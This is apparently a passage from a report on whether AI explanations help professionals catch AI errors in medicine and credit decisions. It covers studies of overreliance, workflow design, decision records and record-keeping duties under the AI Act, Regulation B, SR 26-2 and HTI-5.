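Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses far less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list looks complete, so radiologists stop considering anything else. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard answer, so the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the standard answer probably came mostly from the cases the AI got right.

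The AI also got 16 of the 20 cases right in this format instead of 15, because asking a language model to reason in steps can change its answer. Each case is worth 5 points of a radiologist's score, so part of the 7.2-point advantage may reflect better advice rather than a better explanation.

The team tried to correct for this in two ways. The advantage remained when they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. But the reasoning no longer had a significant effect when they kept only the cases in which the AI was right in every format or wrong in every format. They note that this second analysis excludes the cases where AI support mattered most. Even so, the experiment is better evidence that radiologists do well with step-by-step advice than that the steps help them catch errors.

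GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any of the groups, so a radiologist who copied all its answers would have scored higher than her colleagues.

### Why the results differ

The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' experience and were working in their own field, while the primary care physicians were working outside theirs. A specialist who reads that a tumour in the eye probably spread to the liver can consider whether such tumours usually do that, but a lay person can only judge whether the claim sounds reasonable.

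Participants could also check more of the explanation in the radiology task than in the dermatology experiments. The radiology cases included a description of the patient, so a radiologist could compare each step with the symptoms and the scan. In the dermatology experiments, participants had only a photograph, and much of the rationale concerned subjective features, such as how irregular an edge is.

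The researchers also produced the text in different ways. In radiology, one model produced both the diagnosis and the reasoning. In dermatology, the language model had to argue for an answer it was given, even when that answer was wrong, which makes a good argument for a mistake especially likely. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged a confident tone.

The AI's error rate explains little of the difference. The systems that gave written rationales were right in 83% of cases for lay people, about 79% for physicians and 80% for radiologists. The error rate would matter a great deal in practice, since overreliance does more harm when a system makes more mistakes.

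The results may also conflict less than they seem to. In one experiment, rationales did not significantly reduce physicians' accuracy, and in the other, the advantage of rationales over the standard answer was barely significant. Rationales may be more useful to people who know enough to check them.

A third experiment only partly fits this reading. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images of moles and melanomas. The AI system named features that dermatologists already look for and marked where it found them. The dermatologists' average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, was 79.9% when they saw only the AI's answer and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations.

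Individual results varied widely around that average. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. More experienced dermatologists did not benefit more. Everyone saw the same images first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement may come from a second look.

### When an explanation reveals the fault

An explanation should be most useful when it shows that a model is relying on something irrelevant. A trial published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested this with deliberately biased models. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included chest X-rays. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw the models' predictions with explanations and 231 saw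 the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI and considerably less often with biased models. Explanations did not help them recover the lost accuracy, even when the highlighted information was openly irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

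This result is discouraging for heat maps. Sarah Jabbour, who led the trial, told the University of Michigan that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Clinicians may see a highlighted patch of bone without realising that the model is using bone density as a sign of age. They may also assume that the model has detected something they missed.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Explanations helped in two of these, made matters worse in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one.

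In one of the two negative studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians assessed breast cancer cases, and their accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. Both positive studies used designs intended to counter overreliance, one by slowing the clinician down and the other by presenting opposing arguments. Six studies are too few to settle the question, but hospitals have little reason to treat ordinary heat maps as a safeguard.

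### Trust and measured performance

In the same review, the evidence looks favourable when researchers ask clinicians for their opinions. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it. Clinicians found explanations useful in 20 of 22 studies, and none reported that they were useless.

Accuracy improved in 23 of 34 studies, but this count overstates the benefit of explanations. One study counted as an improvement tested 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's output, and 88.5% with the output and its heat maps. The heat maps therefore added less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. The studies are also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight of them as having a low risk of bias.

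In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians about five invented patients whom a model had identified as likely to deteriorate. For each patient, the clinicians saw feature scores, a counterfactual and a rule listing conditions sufficient for the prediction. They then rated statements, such as whether the explanation increased their trust, on a scale from −2 to +2. These ratings show what the clinicians thought of the explanations, but not whether the explanations would help them catch wrong predictions.

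Feature scores ranked highest for trust (0.54), ahead of counterfactuals (0.37) and rules (0.30). Clinicians also said feature scores helped them most in understanding the model. Nearly half wanted several kinds of explanation together, and about three-quarters wanted only the few most important feature scores. After using the explanations, physicians considered them more important than before, while nurses' opinions did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses have less use for explanations because they follow set protocols more often.

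Before and after each explanation, clinicians ranked the five facts about the patient that they considered most important, which provided one measure that did not rely on opinions. Feature scores shifted the rankings by an average of 0.81 positions, compared with 0.68 for rules and 0.54 for counterfactuals. So the explanations slightly influenced how clinicians thought about the patients.

On this basis, Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals show feature scores first. This is reasonable advice about what clinicians like, but the study did not measure whether anyone's judgement improved. The clinicians had no wrong recommendations to catch, because an expert had confirmed that all five patients appeared to be at high risk. Clinicians may also overestimate how well they understand what they see. In one study in the imaging review, 27 ophthalmologists' understanding of AI outputs often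 differed from their own estimate of it.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* likewise reports that explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and their confidence in their diagnoses. More trust helps when a system is reliable, but if clinicians trust it more in the cases where it is wrong, they will do worse, as the lay people did with written rationales.

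### Test cases and real patients

In most of these experiments, people judged photographs, scans or written cases with no patient present, so explanations could look better or worse than they would on a ward. A doctor at the bedside can take a temperature or ask when the pain began, which gives her more ways to discover that the AI is wrong. But she may have other patients waiting and no time to open the explanation. Real systems can also make mistakes much less often than experimental ones, so clinicians may be less alert to errors.

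Ud Din and colleagues found only one study in which clinicians used explanations in real time with real patients. In that study, 45 emergency physicians used a fairly accurate AI system with heat maps and did not change their diagnoses, so the explanations neither misled them nor helped them catch mistakes. A hospital therefore can't assume that an improvement measured with test cases will appear once doctors start using the system.

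### Credit officers and the nearest comparison

Medical results have limited relevance to credit officers, who mostly work with tables and documents instead of images. Parole decisions are closer in form to credit decisions, since someone reads a short file, receives a risk recommendation and grants or refuses a request.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no expertise in parole to decide invented cases adapted from real criminal records. In varying order, participants worked alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers simulated the recommendations and the charts. The recommendations were right exactly half the time, so they contained no useful information about who would reoffend.

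Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that was not significant. The chart therefore did not noticeably help them reject wrong recommendations. They also rated the system harder to use with the chart.

Daish and colleagues report a more encouraging result for fairness, but the charts may not have made anyone fairer. The average gap between participants' accuracy for black and for white candidates was 27 percentage points when they worked alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the chart. However, participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who was right 60% of the time and treated both groups the same would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over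 32. The team ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter, but their results are close to what chance alone would produce.

Neither result necessarily applies to a trained officer who knows her bank's policy and has a real score in front of her. A bank that wants to know whether explanations help its officers has to test those officers on its own files. This is harder than testing doctors, because if the bank refuses the courier, it never learns whether he would have repaid. Even if he would have, an estimated risk of 30% could still have been right.

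The bank can avoid this problem by planting mistakes that a careful officer should be able to find. It could take old applications and add a default that belongs to someone else, or leave a digit out of the applicant's income, then rerun the model. Some officers would see the new score alone and others would see it with an explanation. The bank could count how many planted mistakes each group found, and how often each group wrongly rejected a sound recommendation.

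## How work procedures decide whether explanations are used

A credit officer at work may never open the explanation, whereas researchers in an experiment show it to people and ask them to consider it.

Suppose the courier's application reaches the credit officer with "refuse" already at the top of the page. She reads his bank statements after seeing that word, so she may well read them as evidence for it. She has to click twice to see the feature scores. She can agree with the recommendation by pressing a button, but to disagree she has to fill in a form and get a manager to sign it, and her name goes into a monthly report on overrides.

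### Four minutes for each file

An officer who handles 120 files in an eight-hour day has an average of four minutes for each. If she disputes 20 recommendations and spends 16 minutes on each, she uses 320 of her 480 minutes and has an average of 96 seconds for each of the other 100 files.

| Recommendations she disputes | Time they take | Time left for each other file |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 minutes | 4 minutes |
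| 10 | 160 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 20 | 320 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| 30 | 480 minutes | None |

In 96 seconds, the credit officer can compare the applicant's stated income with a payslip and check that the missed payment behind the score is his. She can't work out his household budget or ring him about an odd transaction. Because she is only checking for obvious errors in the data, she can tell an applicant that the figures were right, but not that she assessed his case and would have refused him herself. The bank would struggle to show that she had a real influence on those 100 decisions, which matters under Article 22 of the GDPR.

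Each dispute also takes time away from other applicants. An officer who has disputed 20 files by mid-afternoon has a strong reason to agree with the model on the rest, whatever the explanations show.

### Committing to a judgement first

A bank or hospital can hide the model's recommendation until the professional has recorded their own view. The recommendation then can't influence their first judgment, and any disagreement is visible. In the dermatology experiments, whether participants saw the recommendation before or after forming their own view made no significant difference to final accuracy, but they were judging photographs for a study.

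For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months in three departments of a large American hospital, watching 40 radiologists diagnose lung cancer, breast cancer and delayed bone growth in children. In all three departments, radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the AI's result. None of the AI tools explained its results, and each disagreed with the radiologists in most of the cases observed.

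Only the lung specialists regularly considered the AI's results. When the tool circled a spot they had passed over, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices and compared the scan with earlier ones. One radiologist examined three circles he hadn't expected, rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

The breast specialists each assessed more than 100 patients a day, averaging less than three minutes per case. They usually glanced at the areas the tool had marked and dismissed them. One called the tool "just another step for me to do". The bone specialists looked again at the same X-ray and the same textbook, and rarely changed their minds. They estimated bone age in whole years, so they didn't know how to interpret a tool's result of 11 years and 8 months.

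Committing first was therefore not enough to make radiologists engage with the AI. Time pressure probably explains part of the difference, but the bone specialists handled only about half as many cases a day as the breast specialists and still didn't engage. They had little to check the AI's answer against, because a single X-ray offers far less to explore than a CT scan. Lebovitz and colleagues add that people have less reason to investigate a tool's results if they think it draws on no more knowledge than they have.

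The study can't show which department was right, because Lebovitz and colleagues did not have full information on what later happened to the patients. The breast specialists may have been sensible to ignore a tool that marked so much harmless tissue. The software behind the bone-age tool could have produced heat maps, but the hospital had not installed them. Installing them might not have changed much, because heat maps have since done little to help clinicians catch errors.

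A credit officer has plenty of evidence to check a score against, such as bank statements and payslips, but little time. If she spends the first minute of her 96 seconds forming a provisional judgement, she has 36 seconds to compare it with the model's. That is enough to identify the files that need 16 minutes, as long as her provisional judgement is more than a guess. The bank could help by asking her for one specific figure, such as the amount the courier would have left each month after rent and debts. She would then also have a reason of her own to give him.

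### Explanations on demand

A professional who has already formed a view can save time by opening explanations only when the system disagrees. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina a mock-up of a tool that rates the risk of treatment failing to control the virus. One participant would click for an explanation if the tool rated a patient as high-risk and the participant didn't, but probably not if the two agreed.

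Clinicians in intensive care have similar preferences. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026), 14 Australian doctors and nurses discussed a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Half of them wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional.

The researchers also showed the clinicians two conflicting explanations of the same alert. One method's top factor matched the vital sign that had triggered the alert, while none of the other method's three factors did. The disagreement didn't worry the clinicians much. They would examine the patient in any case and cared more about whether the alert was accurate.

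That attitude makes sense when an alert only sends somebody to the bedside, but it would be a bad one for a credit officer who copies the top factor into a refusal letter. Since every alert in the study was correct, the interviews don't show how clinicians would respond to a poor explanation of a false alarm.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen it perform well. None of the 14 participants was using an AI-driven tool at the time, so their conclusion was largely a prediction. But an earlier study of a working system supports it. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who had used TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis, for at least six months. The page where doctors responded to an alert also listed the measurements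 the model used, with stars beside the most important ones.

Even so, clinicians made limited use of such features because they had competing demands on their time. They didn't think understanding the system's logic in an individual case would change their decision. They had come to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, and through colleagues' recommendations and published studies. This trust may be well founded, but it concerns the system's general record, and a doctor can't tell from that record whether a particular alert is wrong.

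A more serious weakness of explanations on demand is that nobody opens them when the professional and the model make the same mistake. In the invented sepsis case, a doctor who already suspected sepsis would have no reason to click, and wouldn't discover that the score depended on the hour of the blood sample. The hospital should therefore display some warnings automatically, for example when an important measurement is missing or the main factor isn't medical. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) likewise favour a quick overview with optional detail, after interviewing 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff about a prototype.

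Reading explanations more often does not always lead to better decisions. Some clinicians in the HIV study wanted to know each factor's share of the risk so that they could choose what to do. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, they would address that first. But the mock-up used LIME, whose scores can't show whether arranging a lift to the clinic would help. That limit needs to appear next to the score, where a hurried clinician can see it.

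### Prompts that force reflection

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, try to keep users from agreeing automatically, for instance by making them wait or write down a reason before they can accept a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these designs to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. It cites research in which asking people to consider why the AI might be wrong reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did.

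The effect is not dependable, and a prompt can delay a decision without changing how someone uses the extra time. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots that also summarises this research, reports that in a study of 373 participants, three such designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

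*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. That finding is especially useful to an officer with 96 seconds. She would have to go through a year of bank statements to check an explanation such as "unstable finances", but she could check in a few seconds that the courier missed a card payment in March if the explanation linked to the entry.

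Banks should probably make explanations easier to check before they add prompts. Any prompt should ask the credit officer for something she can find only by checking the file. "Which document confirms the missed payment?" is better than "Have you considered all relevant factors?", because anyone can tick "yes" to the second without opening the file.

### Passing cases to another person

At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a nurse relays a sepsis model's warnings to the doctors treating the patient. The emergency department began using the model, a deep-learning system called Sepsis Watch, in November 2018. It reads patients' records every five minutes and analyses 86 variables, according to Duke Health. When a patient meets its criteria, it alerts a team of rapid response nurses, who have experience with deteriorating patients. Under the procedure in MedPath's copy of the trial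 registration, a nurse then tells the emergency team about the risk and recommends treatment to the team, which places the orders.

The doctor therefore hears from a colleague instead of getting another alert on a screen, and he can ask her questions that no list of feature scores would answer. But this arrangement depends on easily overlooked work. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how introducing the system broke working relationships, which people then had to repair before it could function as intended. PS News (2023) reports that a major difficulty in their two-year study was that the system challenged the established hierarchy between doctors and nurses. A nurse who recommends treatment based on a model's score needs the doctor to take her seriously, and the hospital has to give her the standing to insist.

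Much of what is known about the procedure comes from Duke, which also paid for the system. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) discloses that the outside evaluation had separate funding. These accounts explain the nurses' role, but they don't establish that the nurses helped doctors catch more false alarms.

A bank could instead send disputed files to a second officer. If she also needs 16 minutes per file, 20 disputed files would take two-thirds of her day. She should record her own view before seeing the model's output or her colleague's view, since otherwise she may simply adopt one of them. The bank also needs a rule for who decides if the two officers still disagree.

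Even a good second reader who receives only disputed files would never see the wrong recommendations that the first officer accepted. The bank could also send her a few accepted files, chosen at random and mixed in with the disputed ones so that she can't tell which are which.

A more radical proposal is to stop asking people to check everything. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol call for clearly separating the roles of radiologists and AI in an editorial publicised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* explains that, under one arrangement they propose, AI may handle routine cases alone while radiologists take the ambiguous or critical ones. If the bank left 100 files to the model, the officer would have 24 minutes for each of the other 20.

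Letting the model decide routine cases alone is more honest than presenting a 96-second check as a human decision. But the bank would have to know in advance which cases are routine, and an applicant refused by the model alone would have no human reasoning to question. It would be safer to automate only approvals, like the health insurer that pays high-scoring claims automatically and leaves the rest to its staff.

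### Protected time

The officer needs 12 hours to spend 16 minutes on each of 20 disputed files and four minutes on each of the other 100. That averages six minutes per file, so the bank has to lower her daily quota from 120 files to 80 or hire 50% more officers. If it tells her to "take the time you need" but keeps the quota at 120, she will have less time for the other applicants.

Managers may resist because they bought the system to save time. Lebovitz and colleagues found that AI tools added work in all three radiology departments they studied. A radiologist normally asks a colleague for a second opinion only when she is in doubt, but the AI gave one on every case, even simple ones. The researchers warn that managers who believe vendors' promises of efficiency may cut the time for each judgement, and so encourage people to ignore the AI's results or accept them without thought.

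Extra time is worthwhile only if professionals can use it to learn more about the case. An officer who can request documents and rerun the model can do a lot with 16 minutes. If she has only the score and a one-page summary, she can learn little more, much like the bone specialists with their single X-ray.

### Overriding without penalty

When TREWS issues an alert, doctors can confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until they know more. Over two years at five hospitals, clinicians entered a response to 89% of the system's 31,591 alerts, and to 53% within an hour. Henry and colleagues contrast this with 6% to 45% for most alert systems. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so declining to confirm one was ordinary and didn't make a clinician seem difficult.

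These figures show that clinicians responded, but not how carefully they considered an alert or whether they were right to dismiss it. The study's leader also had a commercial interest in the system. Becker's Hospital Review's *Early warnings, few false alerts* identifies her as the founder and chief executive of Bayesian Health, which sells it.

The "pause" option is worth copying. A credit officer who suspects a refusal is wrong but can't yet prove it should be able to ask the courier for another document without having to accept or override the recommendation that day.

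Clinicians can face pressure not to override an AI tool even when no rule punishes them for it. One of the Australian doctors expected colleagues to use AI tools as "bargaining chips" in arguments, because people trust data more than somebody's intuition. Several TREWS users feared that regulators might use such systems to standardise care even where the clinician disagreed.

If a credit officer overrides a refusal and the applicant stops paying, everyone can see that she was wrong, but if she accepts a mistaken refusal, nobody finds out that the applicant would have repaid. A bank that judges officers by their losses will therefore teach them to accept refusals, even if its policy allows them to override them.

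Complete freedom to override the model would be risky too, because an officer might use it to favour people she likes. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that having to explain why they overruled an AI result might motivate professionals to investigate it. But if only overrides need an explanation, agreeing with the model takes less effort. The bank should ask for a short reason whether she follows the model or overrides it, at least for refusals, and review a sample of both kinds of decision. Reviewers should assess whether her reasons were sound given the information she had, not how often she departed from the model.

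### Slower work and irritated users

All these measures take time, and users often dislike them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Interrupting people too much can also increase their mental workload and make them perform worse.

Users' dislike alone is a weak reason to drop a measure that works, but annoyed users find ways around a procedure. An officer who has to justify every routine approval will soon paste in the same sentence each time. A 30-second prompt on all 120 files would take her an hour a day. Limiting the prompt to 20 files would cut that to ten minutes and make it easier to take seriously.

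Timing also matters, because a compulsory pause before antibiotics could harm a patient who has sepsis. The doctor on the night shift should be able to treat her first and note his reasons afterwards, with a fuller review in the morning, when test results may show whether she still needs the drugs. After feedback from clinicians, the TREWS developers held back alerts until the patient showed signs of organ dysfunction, which gave doctors something to verify but delayed the warning.

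Elsewhere, the procedure already includes a later human step. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports that psychologists at a Danish online clinic were willing to rely on an AI tool to screen patients before an interview if safeguards such as suicide-risk flags were in place, but were not ready to trust it in riskier situations. The interview gives the psychologist a chance to correct the tool before anyone decides on treatment.

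A bank can also have its officers spend the most time on refusals, where it owes the applicant an explanation. Suppose the model recommends approving 80 of the officer's 120 files and refusing 40. If she spends a minute on each approval, she has ten minutes for each refusal, which is enough to work out the courier's budget. The approvals still need some checking, because a loan the borrower can't afford also does harm, but the bank could do much of this checking with automatic limits on repayments relative to income.

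## What must be recorded for a decision to be explained later

An officer who refuses the courier a loan in May can tell him why that afternoon, because she has just spent ten minutes on his budget. If he asks in October, she and the old model may both be gone, and the credit agency may have updated his file. If an outside company runs the scoring system, the bank may not have a copy of the version it used in May.

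What the bank can still tell him depends on its decision record, which stores the inputs, model version, output, explanation and human action for his case.

### The courier's record

The table shows what a complete record of this invented refusal might contain.

| Field | Entry for 12 May | Question it helps to answer | What the bank can't say without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood | Income 2,200 euros a month; one year in business; one missed card payment; overdrawn on 19 of the last 90 days | "Did you have my facts right?" | Whether an error was already there in May |
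| Source of each input | Credit agency report of 11 May for the missed payment; bank statements for the rest | "Where did you get that?" | Who has to correct it |
| Model and cut-off versions | Model 4.2; refusal recommended above 25% | "What rule did you apply to me?" | Whether it treated him like other applicants that day |
| Output and uncertainty | 29% risk of default; range 24% to 34% | "How close was it?" | Whether the case was borderline |
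| Explanation method and reference case | SHAP, compared with an applicant who has none of the three risk factors | "Why was my score so bad?" | What drove the score, and compared with whom |
| What the officer saw | The recommendation and the top two feature scores, opened at 10:40 | "Did she know what the score was based on?" | Whether she could have noticed a fault |
| What she did | Entered her budget at 10:31; refused at 10:52 | "Did a person decide this?" | Whether she had any real influence |
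| Her own reasons | 320 euros a month left to live on, against a minimum of 450; would refuse at any score | "Why was it right to refuse me?" | Anything that justifies the decision |

The record must contain the input values the model received. If an applicant left a box blank and the software filled in the average for all applicants, the application form won't show that. The record must also show when each value became available, especially in a hospital. A blood result that reached the ward at 2:40 may appear in the chart under 1:50, when the nurse took the sample. Anyone reading the chart later could think the doctor had the result when he started the antibiotics at 2:00.

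The range of 24% to 34% comes from retraining the model on different samples of the bank's past loans. The cut-off falls inside this range, so the score alone was a weak basis for a refusal, and the officer's budget matters more. The times in the record show that she entered the budget before she opened the score, which is good evidence that the calculation was her own. A log showing only that the system had generated an explanation wouldn't establish that she ever looked at it.

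*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from source data to action and its effects. It separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the courier's case, the prediction was the 29%, the recommendation was the word "refuse" on the screen, the decision was the officer's refusal, and the execution was the letter the courier received. If the bank keeps only a single field marked "refused", nobody can tell later whether the officer made a decision.

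### Rerunning the explanation on a newer model

Suppose the bank stored the courier's inputs but no explanation. In October, an employee enters the same inputs into the current model, version 5.0, and computes new feature scores. Both versions add up a separate effect for each factor, so each score equals the amount the risk would fall without that factor.

| | Version 4.2, 12 May | Version 5.0, October rerun |
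|---|---|---|
| Risk for the reference case | 12% | 12% |
| Missed card payment | +14 points | +3 points |
| Short trading history | +2 points | +4 points |
| Overdraft use | +1 point | +11 points |
| Courier's risk | 29%, refuse | 30%, refuse |
| His risk without the missed payment | 15%, approve | 27%, refuse |

The rerun gives almost the same risk and still recommends refusal. But if the bank now writes that his overdraft was the main factor in his score, it is giving him a reason that contributed one point in May. Suppose the missed payment belonged to someone else. The letter about his overdraft gives him no reason to check for that error. If the bank had named the missed payment, he could have had it corrected and demanded a new assessment, although his budget would still have counted against him.

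The bank needs the original data as well as the old model, because the data may have changed since the decision. If the credit agency deleted the missed payment in August, version 4.2 would now put him at 15% and recommend approval. The officer would appear to have overridden a recommendation that she followed. Even with the same model and inputs, the feature scores can change if the bank has updated the population it compares applicants with. For methods that sample at random, such as LIME, the bank also needs the random seed, the number that lets the software repeat the same draws.

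A bank should therefore store the explanation when it makes the decision and also keep the old model able to run. The stored explanation is easy to keep and shows what the officer saw. It doesn't cover questions that nobody asked in May, such as what the score would have been if the missed payment wasn't his. To find that out, somebody has to run version 4.2 again on the May data.

The newer model is the right one to use if the courier wants to know how to succeed next time. The bank could tell him, "Your overdraft would be the main factor in your score if you applied today," as long as it doesn't present this as the reason for his May score.

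### How long the law requires records to last

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Banks must keep theirs with the documents that financial services law already requires. Like Articles 13 and 14, these duties do not apply yet.

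Six months would only just cover the courier's complaint. A patient who brings a claim two years after her treatment could find that the logs are gone, and Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting an explanation. What the logs contain is a bigger problem than how long they are kept. The Act lists minimum log entries only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. For other high-risk systems, the logs have to help people detect risks and monitor how the system operates. A provider could probably meet this requirement without storing any feature scores, and the officer may never enter their reasons in the system.

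In the United States, section 1002.12 of Regulation B requires lenders to keep the application, the notice of the decision, any statement of reasons and other recorded information they used to evaluate the application. They must keep these records for 25 months after notifying the applicant, or 12 months for credit to most small businesses, which would include an American courier's van loan. This should cover the score and its inputs, since the lender used them, but the regulation doesn't mention model versions or explanation settings. Applicants have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a lender that deletes its records as soon as the regulation allows may have no evidence to defend itself against a later suit.

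New state law is another reason to store inputs. According to Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026), Colorado will give individuals rights to explanation, correction and human review of certain automated decisions, including lending, from January 2027. A lender can hardly correct an error in a decision without a record of the data used to make it.

### What SR 26-2 asks of American banks

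On 17 April 2026, the American banking regulators replaced the guidance they had used since 2011 on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or makes poor decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is known as SR 26-2. The regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they still can for unsafe practices or breaking the law.

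SR 26-2 encourages banks to keep an inventory of their models, test them before use, monitor their performance and document them. A good inventory would help the courier's bank establish that it was using version 4.2 on 12 May. But the guidance does not cover records of individual decisions. It mentions documentation for tracking "recommendations, responses, and exceptions", but in context these seem to be findings about a model, not the model's recommendations on applicants. A bank could therefore follow all of the guidance and still be unable to tell the courier what his score was.

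SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, so it covers a scoring model but not the rationales a language model writes for that model's scores. Legal 500 warns that the exclusion is not a safe harbour, because general safety rules and the regulators' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers may still apply. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says in *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) that the regulators plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

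An inventory also helps only if it is complete. Legal 500 describes a bank that buys a tool to organise figures from borrowers' accounts. The tool later starts flagging problems and drafting credit memos, and eventually risk ratings change with its output, but nobody has added it to the inventory. A decision record that names only the official scoring model would then omit a system that influenced the officer's view.

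### American health-record software

American hospitals are about to lose one source of information about the predictive tools they use. Since January 2025, federally certified health-record software has had to provide 31 "source attributes" for any predictive tool it offers, such as a sepsis alert. These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and known limits, the data it learned from and how well it performs (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). The software has had to present them in plain language, on the screen or through a link (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

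On 28 October 2026, the federal health IT office, ONC, published a rule called HTI-5 that removes these disclosures, effective 28 December. It also removes software developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) attributes the decision to developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the results of the requirements. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). According to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet the tools themselves, and ONC may return to the subject in its next rule.

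Low use by clinicians is a rather poor argument for removing the disclosures, which are more useful to the hospital committee that chooses the tool and to whoever reviews a complaint a year later. Still, the 31 attributes describe a tool in general and do not include its output for a particular patient on a particular night, so hospitals needed their own decision records even while the rule was in force.

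### What to secure from a vendor

Many of the capabilities that ONC's HTI-5 rule removes from health IT certification will now depend on contracts, and Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises hospitals to review their agreements. Some commenters on the rule feared that vendors would charge hospitals extra for the removed features.

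Banks are in a similar position. SR 26-2 accepts that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, but still expects it to understand how the product works and to monitor the results. For the courier's complaint, the bank needs some more specific promises. Its contract should require the vendor to:

- attach a version number to every output, and announce changes to the model, the cut-off or the explanation method before making them;
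- send the full record of each case to the bank's own systems when the model runs;
- keep retired versions working for as long as applicants can bring claims, or deposit them with a third party;
- rerun a disputed case within about ten days, since the GDPR normally gives the bank one month to answer a request;
- allow the bank to give explanations to applicants, courts and regulators, whatever the confidentiality clause covers;
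- hand over any remaining records if the contract ends or the vendor closes.

None of this requires the vendor to reveal its code. The vendor can keep version 4.2 on its own servers and return only the answer. Because a customer with unlimited reruns could work out the model and copy it, the contract can restrict reruns to disputed cases and routine audits. In Europe, however, the contract can't guarantee complete secrecy, because an authority or court decides how much the applicant may see.

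### Keeping enough data but not everything

The GDPR requires organisations to hold no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. A bank that copied a year of bank statements into every decision record would struggle to comply, and a leak would do more damage. But if the bank deleted the inputs to protect privacy, the applicant could not check them.

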